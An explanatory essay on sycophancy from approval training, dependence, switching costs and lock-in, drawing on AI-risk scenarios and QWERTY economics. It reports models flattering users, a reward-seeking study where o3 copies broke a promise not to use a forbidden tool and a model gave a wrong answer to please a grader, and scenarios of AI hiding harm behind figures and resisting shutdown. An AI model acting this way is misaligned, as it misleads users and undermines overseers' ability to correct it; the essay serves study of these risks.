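# Dependence, switching costs and whether the failures of approval-trained AI can be reversed

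## Approval training, dependence and what it means for an error to be irreversible

Companies that build AI systems such as ChatGPT train them partly on human approval. People compare the system's answers and mark the ones they prefer, and the company adjusts the system to give more answers like those. This method did much to turn raw text predictors into assistants that the public wanted to use. Its weakness is that people sometimes prefer answers that are wrong or bad for them.

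Hospitals, software firms, government offices and private users are building habits and procedures around these systems, which make it harder to go back. People might leave a fault in place because removing it would cost too much, even if everyone agreed it was a fault and the system did nothing to protect itself. Economists call a similar problem with older technologies lock-in. Paul Christiano, one of the researchers who developed training from human feedback, included a version of it in an influential scenario in which society cannot take back control from AI. The likelihood of this depends on where the faults come from and what would have to change to remove them.

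### How approval training works

Approval training means training a model to produce outputs that human raters, or models imitating them, score highly. Its standard form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Lambert (2025) breaks into three steps in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

The developer starts with a language model that can only continue a text, and trains it on examples of questions with good answers until it reliably answers questions. Without this training, a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was" named George W. Bush, then continued with text about internet gambling law and plant breeders' rights.

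Next, people compare two or more answers to the same prompt and choose the best one. People can't rate every answer that training requires, so the developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict their choices. It gives each answer a numerical score. Under the usual formula, the Bradley–Terry model, the difference between two answers' scores determines the probability that a rater would prefer one to the other. If the scores are equal, the odds are even, and the larger the difference, the more likely a rater is to prefer the higher-scoring answer.

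Finally, the main model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the main model's internal settings to make high-scoring answers more likely. Developers usually add a penalty for straying too far from the model they started with.

RLHF is only one part of training a modern assistant. Developers also reward models for results that a program can check, such as a correct sum or code that passes its tests, and they often use an AI judge with written criteria in place of a human rater.

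The reward model's score is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for a goal that is harder to measure. Proxy failure is the harm that arises when a system scores well on the proxy but badly on the goal. Lambert describes a typical course in which the score keeps climbing through training while the quality of the answers rises, peaks and then falls. Some models learned to write long, confident answers that helped nobody, and others learned to repeat certain rare words that raised the score. More training of the same kind does not fix this, because the model has become better at what the developer measured.

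### How a wrong answer can win

Suppose a shopkeeper tells the model that cutting a price by 20 percent and then raising it by 20 percent restores the original price, and asks whether that is right. It isn't, because a price of 100 falls to 80 and then rises only to 96. Before approval training, say, the model agrees with the shopkeeper in one in five replies and corrects the mistake in the rest. Raters then compare the two kinds of reply. Some share the shopkeeper's mistake, and others know better but find agreement more supportive, so the agreeing reply wins 60 percent of the comparisons.

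Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out what follows from a tilt like this one. (Sycophancy is the research term for a model's habit of telling users what they want to hear.) In the idealised training that they analyse, the probability of a reply $y$ after training is

$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(y)\, e^{\beta r(y)}$$

where $\pi_{\text{base}}$ is its probability before training, $r$ its reward and $\beta$ the strength of the optimisation. A 60–40 split gives the agreeing reply a reward about 0.41 higher, which multiplies the odds of agreement by 1.5 for each unit of $\beta$. Those odds start at 1 to 4. At $\beta = 1$ the model agrees with the shopkeeper 27 percent of the time, at $\beta = 5$ it agrees 65 percent of the time, and at $\beta = 10$ it agrees 94 percent of the time. A mild preference among the raters has become a settled habit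 in the model. Had they preferred the correction by the same 60–40, the same pressure would have driven agreement below 1 percent.

Approval training can produce sycophancy even when the raters choose honestly, the reward model predicts their choices accurately, and the algorithm works as designed. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) offers another explanation that doesn't require any intent to deceive. A useful model has to take account of what it reads in a conversation, and it may agree with a user's factual error because it gives the user's view too much weight. The models in the paper's tests deferred to claims from every kind of source, and deferred more to sources that looked trustworthy.

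Shapira and colleagues tested publicly available reward models on factual questions in which the user leans towards a wrong answer. They generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each question and scored them all with the models. The agreeing replies had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 percent of the questions. When the researchers then drew several replies to a question and kept the top-scoring one, sycophancy became more common on those questions and less common on the others, as the theory predicts.

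Raters' preference for agreement is weaker than the shopkeeper example might suggest. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) measured how much more often raters preferred the more agreeable answer to the less agreeable one in three large collections of human ratings. The margins were 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points, and they were often widest where the user was right. But on mistaken claims about morals and relationships, visitors to Chatbot Arena, a site where the public votes between models, favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points, slightly more than the 20 points in the example. In a collection from annotators in five countries, raters slightly favoured the less agreeable answer on such claims.

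Sycophancy also has other causes. In one experiment by the same team, a small model's rate of inappropriate agreement was about 3 points higher with AI judges whose criteria stressed values such as empathy and supportiveness than with judges whose criteria played those values down. Placing a profile of the user before the question raised the rate by about 7 points across 14 models. A developer therefore could not remove sycophancy just by cleaning one set of ratings.

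### Models that side with the grader

The model in the shopkeeper example doesn't need any concept of raters. But a model might also learn to represent its grader, whatever process scores its outputs, and aim for its approval. This is hard to detect because such a model behaves the same as one that aims to do what its developer wants, as long as the grader rewards what the developer wants.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to separate the two. Researchers from OpenAI and the evaluation company Apollo Research took copies of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different stages of one training run. They trained these copies further on thousands of invented memos, articles and papers about what the grader and OpenAI's leadership wanted. In one version, the grader rewarded finishing the task at all costs while the leadership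 demanded honesty. In the other, the grader rewarded honesty while the leadership demanded finishing the task at all costs. Each copy was then given a coding task that it could not finish without a certain editing tool, which it had to promise a supervisor not to use.

The copy of the model from late in training broke its promise 87 percent of the time when it had learned from documents that the grader rewarded completion, and 9 percent of the time when it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For a copy from early in training, the figures were 40 and 24 percent. The late copy was already breaking the promise about 87 percent of the time before it saw any documents, so the main effect came from learning that the grader rewarded honesty. In tests on harmless points of coding style, the grader's influence on the model also grew over training, while how it resolved conflicts between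 the other authorities changed little.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), the team's shorter account of the work, includes a transcript that shows the tendency. A user asked for a random odd number, a stray block of data contained a hint that a grader rewarded even ones, and the model answered 4.

This is good evidence that training can teach a model to try to satisfy its grader, but it is less direct evidence about approval training. The results come from a single run of one model family, on short coding tasks, before any safety training, and the grader in the documents was an automated scorer of code. The experiment does not show whether a chatbot forms a comparable picture of its human raters.

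### What can stand in the way of a correction

A fault in a widely used system can persist because nobody notices it. Approval training makes this more likely, since an answer that fooled the raters will probably fool the users too. Højmark and colleagues add that a model that aims at its grader's judgment may score highly on the evaluations that should expose it.

A fault can also persist because an AI system acts to prevent its own correction or removal. This is called strategic resistance, and much of the writing on AI risk concerns it. A model might, for example, seek its grader's approval to avoid being modified.

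The remaining obstacle to correcting a fault is the switching cost, which is everything that people would lose or spend in moving to another system, whether in money, time, skill or attachment. This cost can keep a fault in place even when everyone knows about the fault and the system obeys all instructions, including an instruction to shut down. Entrenchment is the growth of that cost as people and institutions build around the system. The question of whether entrenchment alone can make errors permanent therefore concerns only switching costs.

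Much of the harm from dependence comes from users losing the ability to do things for themselves. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes overreliance, which is accepting a wrong output or delegating a decision unwisely on a particular occasion, from overdependence, which is a lasting pattern of substituting the system for one's own judgment and learning. A doctor who follows one mistaken diagnosis from the system has overrelied on it. If a hospital department reorganizes its work around the system and its staff lose the ability to diagnose unaided, it has reduced its fallback capacity, meaning the people, skills and procedures that let work continue without the system.

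Ibrahim and colleagues argue that dependence on language models could do more harm than dependence on pocket calculators did. Calculators are highly reliable and replaced a narrow skill, mental arithmetic. Language models still make errors, and people need the abilities at stake, such as critical reasoning, to catch those errors. If they are right, dependence makes faults harder to notice as well as harder to correct, so these obstacles would be harder to separate in practice, for example in a hospital, than in theory.

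### Three grades of irreversibility

People use "irreversible" for very different situations. Some errors can be reversed but only at great expense, as when an organisation discovers the fault and spends two painful years replacing the system. Others have a remedy that somebody could pay for, but they are never reversed because the people with the power to decide always find it cheaper to carry on. An error is permanent only when no available effort would remove it, for instance because the last people who understood the earlier way of working have died and left no usable records.

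An error can move from the first grade to the second through delay alone. Suppose a fault does 10 million dollars of damage a year, and removing it would cost 30 million today and another 12 million for each year of waiting, as more work comes to depend on the system. Managers who look five years ahead count 50 million in avoided damage. They would pay for the correction today or next year, when it costs 42 million, but not the year after, when it costs 54 million, or at any later point. Managers who look twenty years ahead would still find the correction worthwhile after fourteen years of delay. This result depends on the assumption that the cost keeps growing. If rebuilding gets cheaper with time, waiting can bring a correction nearer.

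An error that nobody ever reverses harms people as much as one that cannot be reversed. The difference matters to anyone who wants to intervene, because a law, a subsidy or a cheaper substitute can end the first kind but not the second. Past cases can show that correction came late or has not come yet, but they can hardly show that it never will, because an error that has lasted twenty years may still be corrected.

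Reversing an error is also different from undoing its harm. Switching off a system that gives bad medical advice stops the advice but does not help the patients who have already followed it.

### Changing supplier and correcting the whole class

A vendor switch replaces one supplier's AI system with another's of the same general kind. Class-wide correction fixes or removes a fault that all systems of a kind share. A firm that finds its chatbot insecure or overpriced can solve the problem with a vendor switch. But if the fault comes from the way every supplier trains its models, the firm will bear the cost of switching and the new system will have the same fault.

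Sycophancy looks like a fault that AI suppliers share. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested 11 models, including systems from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and DeepSeek, and found that on average they endorsed users' actions 49 percent more often than people did. When the models read accounts of quarrels in which an online community had judged the writer to be in the wrong, they sided with the writer in 51 percent of cases. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) covers 102 models from 17 companies, including those behind the leading chat products of September 2026. Every model gave users more considerations in favour of their initial leaning than against it. The amount varied between models, so a careful buyer could reduce sycophancy by changing supplier, but could not avoid it with any of the models tested. There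 was no upward trend over time.

Fixing a fault shared by a whole class of AI systems requires much more than switching suppliers. Either all the suppliers must change their training, or users must give up the whole class and rely on what they can still do without it. The ease of switching suppliers is therefore weak evidence that a shared fault would be easy to remove.

Shared faults do sometimes go away. In 2023 a chat version of Meta's Llama 2 refused to explain how to "kill" a Linux process, a routine computing task, on the ground that it should not harm living beings. Anthropic's Claude 2.1 refused a nearly identical request. Lambert reports that such refusals have become less prominent as the industry settled on a narrower set of harms and developers changed their training data. But needless refusals annoy users, so each company had its own reason to fix them. Flattery gives companies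 the opposite incentive. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, participants rated sycophantic answers as better, placed more trust in the models that gave them, and were more inclined to use those models again. A company that stopped its model from flattering users might well lose customers to one that had not.

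## The scenario in which society cannot take back control from systems that pursue proxies

A company that leaves flattery in its chatbot because customers like it is pursuing a proxy, user satisfaction, at the expense of users' real interests. In *What failure looks like*, Christiano (2019) imagined this happening throughout society, in businesses, police forces and legislatures at once, until people could no longer correct it. In the second part of the essay, AI systems seek power for themselves and strategically resist correction. Christiano explained much less fully why people could not correct the systems in the first part, which only pursue proxies.

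### Getting what can be measured

People who want a voter, Bob, to support a candidate, Alice, can try many ways of persuading him and keep whatever works. Helping Bob work out whether Alice would bring about the society he wants is harder, because no quick result shows whether the help was any good. Machine learning finds what works by trial and error, or predicts what will work, so Christiano expected it to improve persuasion much faster than that kind of help. For the same reason, it can lower reported crime more easily than it can prevent crime, and raise people's reported satisfaction more easily than it can improve their lives.

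In the scenario, organisations gradually hand their decisions to AI systems that pursue proxies. A police force might use AI to reduce complaints and make residents feel safer, and for a time residents benefit. Later, the easiest ways left to improve the figures are to hide police failures and intimidate people who might complain. People catch some of these abuses, choose better measures and ban particular tricks. Eventually the arrangement becomes too complicated for people to work out how to fix it, so they use AI systems for that too, and those systems pursue proxies of their own. A country that slows down falls behind economically and militarily. Meanwhile people really are getting richer, and well-informed observers disagree about whether anything has gone wrong.

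Tobias Baumann objected in a comment on the essay that human organisations already pursue numerical targets, and that a sufficiently general AI should be able to pursue goals that are hard to measure. Christiano agreed that AI need not favour measurable goals, but said that the essay described what was most likely to go wrong in practice. Seven years later, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks whose success is easy to verify and on open-ended ones. When they had leading AI agents write research papers, expert reviewers rejected the papers. This supports Christiano's premise that AI does better at tasks with measurable goals, but the scenario also requires institutions to keep delegating to AI and then be unable to stop.

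### Five reasons why a correction might not come

Clarke (2020), in *Clarifying “What failure looks like”*, asked why society would stay stuck in such a state, and proposed five mechanisms.

One reason society might not take back control is short-term incentives. Clarke's example is software that predicts where crime will occur and is biased against people of colour. A police chief who stops using it may see reported crime rise and lose their job, even if every department would be better off under a common limit. Rohin Shah, who wrote a newsletter on AI alignment research, doubted that continuing to use the software would be a mistake. He suggested that people might, on reflection, prefer less crime with a biased algorithm to more crime with only human bias. Clarke accepted the point, but added that the choice should also account for the risk that the algorithm becomes entrenched.

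Regulatory capture is the second mechanism. People who profit from the systems will lobby against limits on them, as Facebook did when it spent $17 million on lobbying the US government in 2019. The third is genuine ambiguity about whether things are going well, because the systems improve the very figures people would use to judge this. Anyone who thinks something is wrong has only a vague unease as evidence against those figures.

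The fourth mechanism is dependency and the loss of skills that follows from it. Society may reach a point where it cannot function without the systems and no longer has people who could do the systems' work.

The fifth is opposition to correction, which Clarke divides into two forms. In one, the systems do so well on what is measured that people become less and less likely to realise anything is wrong. In the other, the systems act to prevent their own removal. A system that aims to keep complaints low has a reason to prevent its own shutdown, because complaints would rise without it. How far it would go depends on how general it is. Clarke thinks that a narrow system which minimises complaints by the end of each day might offer better protection to people who don't complain, but would not run a long campaign to persuade the public that complaining is pointless. A more general system might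 divide the opposition or cut the funding for research into better systems.

Clarke holds that incentives, capture and ambiguity delay a correction, while dependency and opposition might prevent it altogether. Climate change illustrates the delay. Power companies that burn fossil fuels can undercut those that don't, five oil companies have spent €251 million on lobbying the European Union since 2010, and scientists did not reach a consensus on the cause until the 1990s. Some of the damage is now permanent, but Clarke points out that this is due to the physics of the climate. It does not show that a society can become unable to stop burning fossil fuels.

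### Whether dependency would be enough

Clarke gives two different accounts of dependency. In a summary near the start of the essay, Clarke lists it among the causes of permanent lock-in. But later, just before discussing opposition, Clarke asks whether people would eventually notice the problem and fix it, even if that meant retraining and upheaval, and relies on opposition to explain why they would fail. On this second account, dependency makes correction difficult, but it takes opposition to make it impossible. Shah named both as his main reasons for expecting lock-in, without asking whether either would be enough alone. Christiano seems to have settled on opposition. A commenter on the 2019 essay quotes his later view that "misaligned power-seeking is the main way the problem is locked in".

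The best argument that dependence might be enough to stop society from taking back control is Clarke's thought experiment about electricity. Suppose researchers found that using electricity would make humanity's long-term future worse. Clarke expects that people would look for ways to modify the network and some would try to discredit the research, but hardly anyone would give up electricity. Giving it up would destabilise society and make war more likely. Even if it were the best choice, short-term incentives and lobbying would stand in the way.

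The comparison with electricity is convincing about giving the service up, but people could also correct a fault by modifying the network. If one way of generating power caused the harm, engineers could replace it without interrupting supply, as many countries have done with coal plants. Dependence prevents a correction only when people cannot separate the harm from the service. In Christiano's scenario they can't, because nobody knows how to build AI that pursues anything better than a proxy. If researchers found out how, society could replace the systems without giving up the work they do, and dependence would be a much smaller obstacle. The scenario therefore requires an unsolved technical problem as well as dependence, and Christiano's own median expectation was that people would solve that problem well enough to avoid catastrophe.

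If the technical problem stayed unsolved, people would have to fall back on their own abilities. Clarke expects that a society in which AI does most of the work of doctors, lawyers and managers would save money by closing most of the schools that train them. Earlier revolutions in farming and industry also destroyed skills, but most stages of production still needed people.

Rebuilding a profession can take surprisingly long. Suppose a country has 100,000 doctors who each work for 40 years, so that 2,500 retire and 2,500 qualify every year. If it closes its medical schools, it will have 50,000 doctors after twenty years. If it then reopens the schools at their old size, the number stays at 50,000 for another twenty years, because older doctors are still retiring as fast as new ones qualify. Getting back to 100,000 takes forty years from the reopening, or twenty if the schools are twice their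 old size. Recovery would be slow and expensive, and many governments would never begin it, but it would be possible. The country would run out of practising doctors to teach new ones only if the schools stayed closed for the full forty years.

*The enrichment paradox* (Park, Kim and Han, 2026) models mathematically how people's capability changes as they delegate more work to AI. The model, calibrated to education, medicine, navigation and aviation, has a critical threshold beyond which dependency is irreversible. It assumes that learning requires some existing capability. The result depends heavily on this assumption, because if people could relearn a skill from textbooks, or from the AI system itself, their dependency could be reversed. Measurements of skill loss are only beginning to appear, for example among doctors who perform colonoscopies with AI assistance.

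Even a trained operator cannot take over a machine that has no manual controls until somebody rebuilds it. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) gives the examples of self-driving cars without steering wheels and industrial control systems without a human interface.

### The precedents of farming and New Zealand

Of Clarke's historical cases, the adoption of farming is the one in which dependency played the largest part. Farming communities grew larger than groups of hunter-gatherers and displaced them, so each group had a reason to start farming. After some generations, they had too many people to feed by foraging and had probably lost many of the skills it required. Yet farming arguably made life worse for thousands of years through epidemics, physical strain and a poorer diet, although Clarke notes that some scholars dispute part of this evidence.

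The move from foraging to farming is a real case of a harmful change that people could not reverse, even though nothing was actively working to keep the crops in place. Pressure from stronger neighbours did make it harder to go back. Later generations greatly reduced the harm from epidemics and malnutrition by improving medicine and the food supply, without returning to foraging, but these improvements came much too late for most of the people who had needed them. As with electricity, dependence ruled out a return to the old way of life but still allowed people to fix problems with the new one.

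In 1769 the Māori were the only inhabitants of New Zealand, and by 1872 the British had a lot of influence over its future. Tribes without guns suffered badly in the Musket Wars, so each tribe had good reason to trade land for guns and tools, even though the sales weakened the Māori as a whole. By 1848 the British had bought more than 30 percent of the country for about 225,000 New Zealand dollars in today's money. Trade at first made the Māori better off, so it was unclear whether British settlement would harm them, and about 540 chiefs signed the Māori version of the Treaty of Waitangi knowing it would bring more settlers. Once the British were established, they broke agreements about the use of land, confiscated more of it and went to war.

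Shah thought this case was quite close to how he would expect the AI failure to happen. If so, it is evidence for strategic resistance. Incentives and ambiguity explain how the Māori ended up in a weak position, but their loss lasted because an organised opponent with its own aims used force to keep its gains. The case gives little reason to think the loss would have lasted without that opponent.

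### Harm that the figures hide

Clarke's other form of opposition, in which good figures conceal the harm, doesn't require a system that resists, and it has already happened with people. US police departments use a management system called CompStat to track crime and police activity, and the figures affect officers' pay and promotion. According to Clarke, who took the case from a podcast, reported crime in New York was down 80 percent in one year, while officers said in interviews that the real fall was about 40 percent. Officers had been recording crimes as less serious than they were, or not recording them at all.

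People eventually found out about the tampering with CompStat figures. Clarke thinks that tampering by AI could be harder to catch, because machine-learning systems are hard to interpret. Shah replied that researchers can inspect such systems far more easily than they can inspect a human brain. Another commenter, Ofer, answered that it is still easier to learn why an editor put a story on the front page than why Facebook's algorithm showed somebody a post, because people can ask the editor. The CompStat case supports Ofer's point, since investigators learned from talking to officers how far off the figures were.

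Donald Hobson, commenting on Christiano's essay, argued that people would notice the failures of a system that learns by trial and error. An AI told to reduce crime might make the reporting forms longer, and people would quickly see what it was doing. It would have to go through many such failures before it found a trick that nobody noticed, and by then people would trust it less. Hobson therefore expected only a moderate gap between what the systems pursue and what people want. But every correction of this kind removes a trick that people can see and leaves the others in place, and approval training has the same weakness.

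In the discussion of the essay, Christiano suggested that developers could probably use approval training to stop AI systems from killing people, by training them to do things that lead to videos people rate as acceptable. But those videos would still look fine by the time society had lost its way, and the facts needed to see the real problem would be too complicated for any human to understand.

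People's standards might also shift with the systems. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and Chugh (2025) propose that language models absorb their users' beliefs, repeat them back, and then learn from the result, so that existing beliefs harden and false ones may become fixed. In data on GPT use, they found sudden and lasting drops in the diversity of ideas after new versions came out. This fits the hypothesis, but less variety in what people discuss does not show that they are stuck with false beliefs.

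Hidden harm of this kind could last a very long time. But if an audit or a whistleblower exposed it, the outcome would again depend on how hard the systems were to change and who had the power to change them.

### How long a half-controlled society could last

Carl Shulman, a researcher who works on AI risk, doubted that society could remain in the state of partial control that Christiano described. In the discussion beneath the essay, he argued that if people had AI systems that mostly did what they intended, they would immediately use them to build better ones and to undo harms such as the manipulation of Facebook users for clicks. He added that if people had lost the power to undo such harms, they would soon lose almost all control over the future.

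Christiano largely accepted that an outright takeover might follow within about a year of the point where people could no longer steer, and that an onlooker might hardly notice the stage in between. He concentrated on that stage because it contained the last chances to prevent the disaster. The scenario is therefore less about entrenchment than it first appears. Switching costs grow over decades as habits form, schools close and offices are rebuilt. If control slips away within a year or so, something faster must be responsible, and in Christiano's account that is AI systems that seek power.

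Shulman's argument also has a weak point, which another commenter, SoerenMind, identified. Systems that only roughly do what people intend may also aim at the wrong thing when people ask them to fix the problem. The plan works if people can check the proposed fixes. Shah was more hopeful and expected people to solve this part of the problem by default, because they would use increasingly capable AI to improve their own reasoning.

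Both hopes seem reasonable where people can test whether a fix worked. AI may well make software repairs cheaper, for example, because a program either passes its tests or fails them. The hopes seem less secure where the only test is whether people like the answer, because an AI adviser trained on approval could share the fault it was supposed to find. And a tool that could undo a harm doesn't give anyone a reason to use it. Facebook could presumably reduce the manipulation of its users today, but it earns money from their clicks.

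### Losing influence without a takeover

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe how humanity could permanently lose control even if no AI system seeks power and each one does what its operator asks. They observe that economies, cultures and states serve people partly because they need people. Governments answer to voters, but they also depend on citizens to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in the army. Even a dictator needs human guards, who might refuse an order. If AI systems supply the revenue and do the work, governments lose much of their reason to listen to citizens.

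States that live on oil revenue are a partial analogy. They need less from their citizens and tend to be less responsive to them, but they still rely on people to run them. No country has yet tested the full argument, which assumes that AI can outcompete people in almost every role.

The process could begin before the technology is ready. Young people may not train for a profession they expect AI to take over, and employers may not pay to train them. Kulveit and colleagues call this anticipatory disinvestment. It leaves fewer people able to do the work, which makes the expected automation more necessary. In the milder outcome they describe, people grow richer while their share of influence shrinks. In the worse one, AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy until people struggle to meet their basic needs.

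Obvious remedies can move the problem elsewhere. If a government taxes AI profits and pays everyone an income, it protects people from poverty but leaves them dependent for their living on a state that no longer needs their taxes. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that the loss of influence could become "effectively irreversible", though they think people can still prevent it.

Unlike Clarke's mechanism of dependency, their account includes the possibility that a society might have the knowledge and money to correct a fault, but the people who want the correction might still be unable to make anyone carry it out. In their account, AI systems do not resist correction, but companies and governments that profit from the present arrangement use their wealth to defend it. Citizens have sometimes won political struggles against opponents of that kind, but usually while those opponents still needed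 their labour.

The danger of dependence is easier to see when a system stops working. *Position: AI Lock-In Is in Progress, and We Must Be Prepared* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) defines AI lock-in as heavy reliance that erodes people's skills and their ability to function independently, and leaves society vulnerable when AI becomes unavailable or compromised. Its scenarios cover individuals, societies and whole nations, with service failures or international conflict making the damage worse. In these scenarios, losing the ability to manage without AI does harm even if nobody is trying to correct the systems. Such a failure would also be a hard test of the claim that society cannot go back, because it would force people to do so without warning.

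### Legal authority and the practical ability to stop

In the second part of Christiano's essay, military leaders give an order and find that the automated forces ignore it. They still hold their offices, but they have lost control. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, argue that a milder loss of control can occur even when the systems obey. An organisation may keep the legal right to switch a system off and physical access to the switch, yet find it increasingly hard to use them because it has no workable alternative. A hospital director, for example, can order staff to shut down the program that assigns beds and schedules operations, but will hesitate, perhaps rightly, if nobody remembers how to do that work by hand.

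Switching off one machine may also fail to stop the process it belongs to, because other copies may keep running and other organisations may already have acted on its output. According to Sienicki and Sienicki, the practical ability to intervene depends on whether people can locate the harmful process, observe what it does and isolate its parts, and on whether somebody has effective authority to act. It also depends on how much essential work relies on the system and how much independent fallback capacity exists. They do not offer a way to measure this ability, but from their list we can see how it can decline while the law stays the same.

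*The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) assumes such a decline, in which restricting some AI systems eventually becomes undesirable or too difficult. But Sienicki and Sienicki say that a claim of irreversibility needs evidence of what has eliminated the realistic alternatives.

Governments and companies can still stop individual systems quickly. In 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Within hours the company disabled both for every customer, according to Noema's *What Humanity Needs To Flourish In The Next Decade* (2026). The order covered two models from one supplier, and customers could switch to other suppliers, so it did not test whether a whole class of systems can be corrected.

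How long this ability lasts depends partly on how fast organisations rebuild themselves around AI. Kapoor and colleagues expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that the pace of AI's effects on society will depend on how fast people and organisations change. They see existing institutions as a source of stability that needs serious reform, and call resilience the most neglected defence against AI's risks. If they are right about the pace, societies have more time to preserve skills and notice faults before they become deeply dependent on AI.

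The same slowness would delay a correction. Clarke worried that institutions move slowly even after a clear warning, and therefore leaned towards thinking that faster AI progress makes a good outcome less likely. Adoption is also easier than correction, because an office can adopt AI on its own as soon as the benefits outweigh the costs, whereas a class-wide correction needs many organisations to act together.

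## The QWERTY keyboard and the economics of lock-in

In the 1890s, offices wanted typewriters with the keyboard that typists already knew, and typists wanted to learn the keyboard that most offices had. Computers still use the layout that won, called QWERTY after the first six letters of its top row. Economists have argued since 1985 about whether it was the wrong one, and their debate produced much of the theory of how people can get stuck with a technology that does nothing to keep them. They call the general phenomenon path dependence, meaning that a present outcome depends on the order of past events as well as on present merits.

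### How typists and offices settled on one keyboard

*Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) traced the layout to a mechanical fault. Christopher Sholes, a printer in Milwaukee, applied for a patent on a writing machine in 1867. Its type bars tended to collide and jam when the typist struck keys in quick succession. The bars hit the paper from below, so the typist couldn't see that a stuck bar was printing the same letter over and over. Sholes spent six years rearranging the keys to reduce the jams. In 1873 the arms maker Remington took over production, and its mechanics moved the R into the top row, which let a salesman peck out TYPE WRITER using only that row.

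According to *Separating Myth from Probability in the Origins and Evolution of QWERTY* (2011), QWERTY came about as close to solving the problem of jamming type bars as could be expected with the resources of 1873. But the problem soon went away. Some rival machines printed from a rotating sleeve and had no type bars. Two successful makers offered an "Ideal" keyboard, whose ten home-row letters can spell over 70 percent of English words. The United States had only about 5,000 QWERTY machines at the start of the 1880s, so a rival layout could still have won.

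David thinks touch typing made QWERTY the standard. It arrived in the late 1880s, and its first teachers taught it on Remington's QWERTY keyboard. A typist's skill was useful only on a machine with the same layout. Each office that bought a QWERTY machine made QWERTY more worth learning, and each typist who learned it made the machines more worth buying. Typists couldn't easily relearn, but manufacturers could change their keys cheaply, so between 1895 and 1905 the main makers of machines without type bars began to offer QWERTY too.

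In the 1930s August Dvorak, a professor at the University of Washington, patented a layout he said was faster, less tiring and easier to learn. Time reported early on that three big manufacturers had built machines with Dvorak's layout but were reluctant to put them on general sale, because millions of typists had trained on QWERTY. Employers had little reason to pay for retraining, since a typist could take the new skill to another firm. David cited US Navy experiments from the 1940s in which faster typing repaid the cost of retraining within ten days. He concluded that competition had driven the industry to standardise too early "on the wrong system".

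### A model of how an early lead becomes permanent

W. Brian Arthur, an economist then at Stanford, worked out how small chance events could decide a contest like this one. According to the Santa Fe Institute's *W. Brian Arthur*, top journals rejected his paper four times in six years before it appeared as *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989). The model was already in his working paper *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983).

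Two technologies, A and B, compete for adopters who arrive one at a time in random order. Each adopter has to choose one and keep it. Half of them, the R-type, have a natural preference for A, and the other half, the S-type, for B. Each technology also becomes more valuable with every earlier adoption, for instance because engineers improve it as they see it in use. If $n_A$ and $n_B$ are the numbers who have already chosen each technology, an R-type adopter gets

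$$a_R + r\,n_A \ \text{ from A} \qquad \text{and} \qquad b_R + r\,n_B \ \text{ from B},$$

where $a_R$ is greater than $b_R$ and $r$ is the value that each earlier adoption adds. This adopter abandons A when B offers more, which happens when

$$n_B - n_A > \frac{a_R - b_R}{r}.$$

Suppose R-type adopters value A at 10 and B at 8, and each earlier adoption of a technology adds 0.5 to its value. They choose B once it leads by more than $(10-8)/0.5 = 4$ adoptions. If five people have chosen B and nobody has chosen A, A is worth 10 to the next R-type adopter and B is worth 10.5.

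Suppose also that S-type adopters have the opposite values, 8 for A and 10 for B, and that anyone who finds the two equal follows their natural preference. Until one technology is five adopters ahead, each new adopter is equally likely to move the lead one step towards A or towards B. Once one is five ahead, every later adopter chooses it, so its lead keeps growing. This is bound to happen eventually, and it takes 25 adopters on average. A and B start with equal chances of winning. If the first adopter prefers A, A's chance rises to 60 percent, and with a lead of two it is 70 percent.

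Reversing the result soon becomes expensive. When A first gets five adoptions ahead, a subsidy of slightly more than 0.5 would persuade the next S-type adopter to choose B. After another hundred adoptions of A, it would take more than 50.5. Arthur concluded that small subsidies to the excluded technology would not bring it back, but large ones could drive out the dominant technology.

Neither technology is better overall in this example, because half the adopters prefer each. Arthur also gave an example in which the worse technology wins even though each adopter makes the best choice available at the time. Everyone faces the same payoffs. A is worth 10 to each of the first ten adopters, 11 to each of the next ten, and so on, while B starts at 4 and rises by 3 with every ten adoptions. The first adopter chooses A, which helps make A still more attractive to later adopters, and nobody ever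 tries B. A hundred adopters get a total of 1,450 from A, but they would have got 1,750 if they had all chosen B.

The model fits a contest between two AI suppliers well, but a fault that both share would survive whichever won. To apply the model to such a fault, we would have to let A represent all approval-trained systems and B some other way of doing the work. B would then not get the improvements that come with use, and would look worse every year to anyone considering it.

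### Whether QWERTY was a mistake

The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis, who doubted that markets often make such errors, re-examined the evidence on keyboards. In *The Fable of the Keys* (Liebowitz and Margolis, 1990), they reported "virtually no evidence" that QWERTY was inferior to Dvorak's layout. They retold the story for general readers in *Typing Errors*, a 1996 article in Reason magazine.

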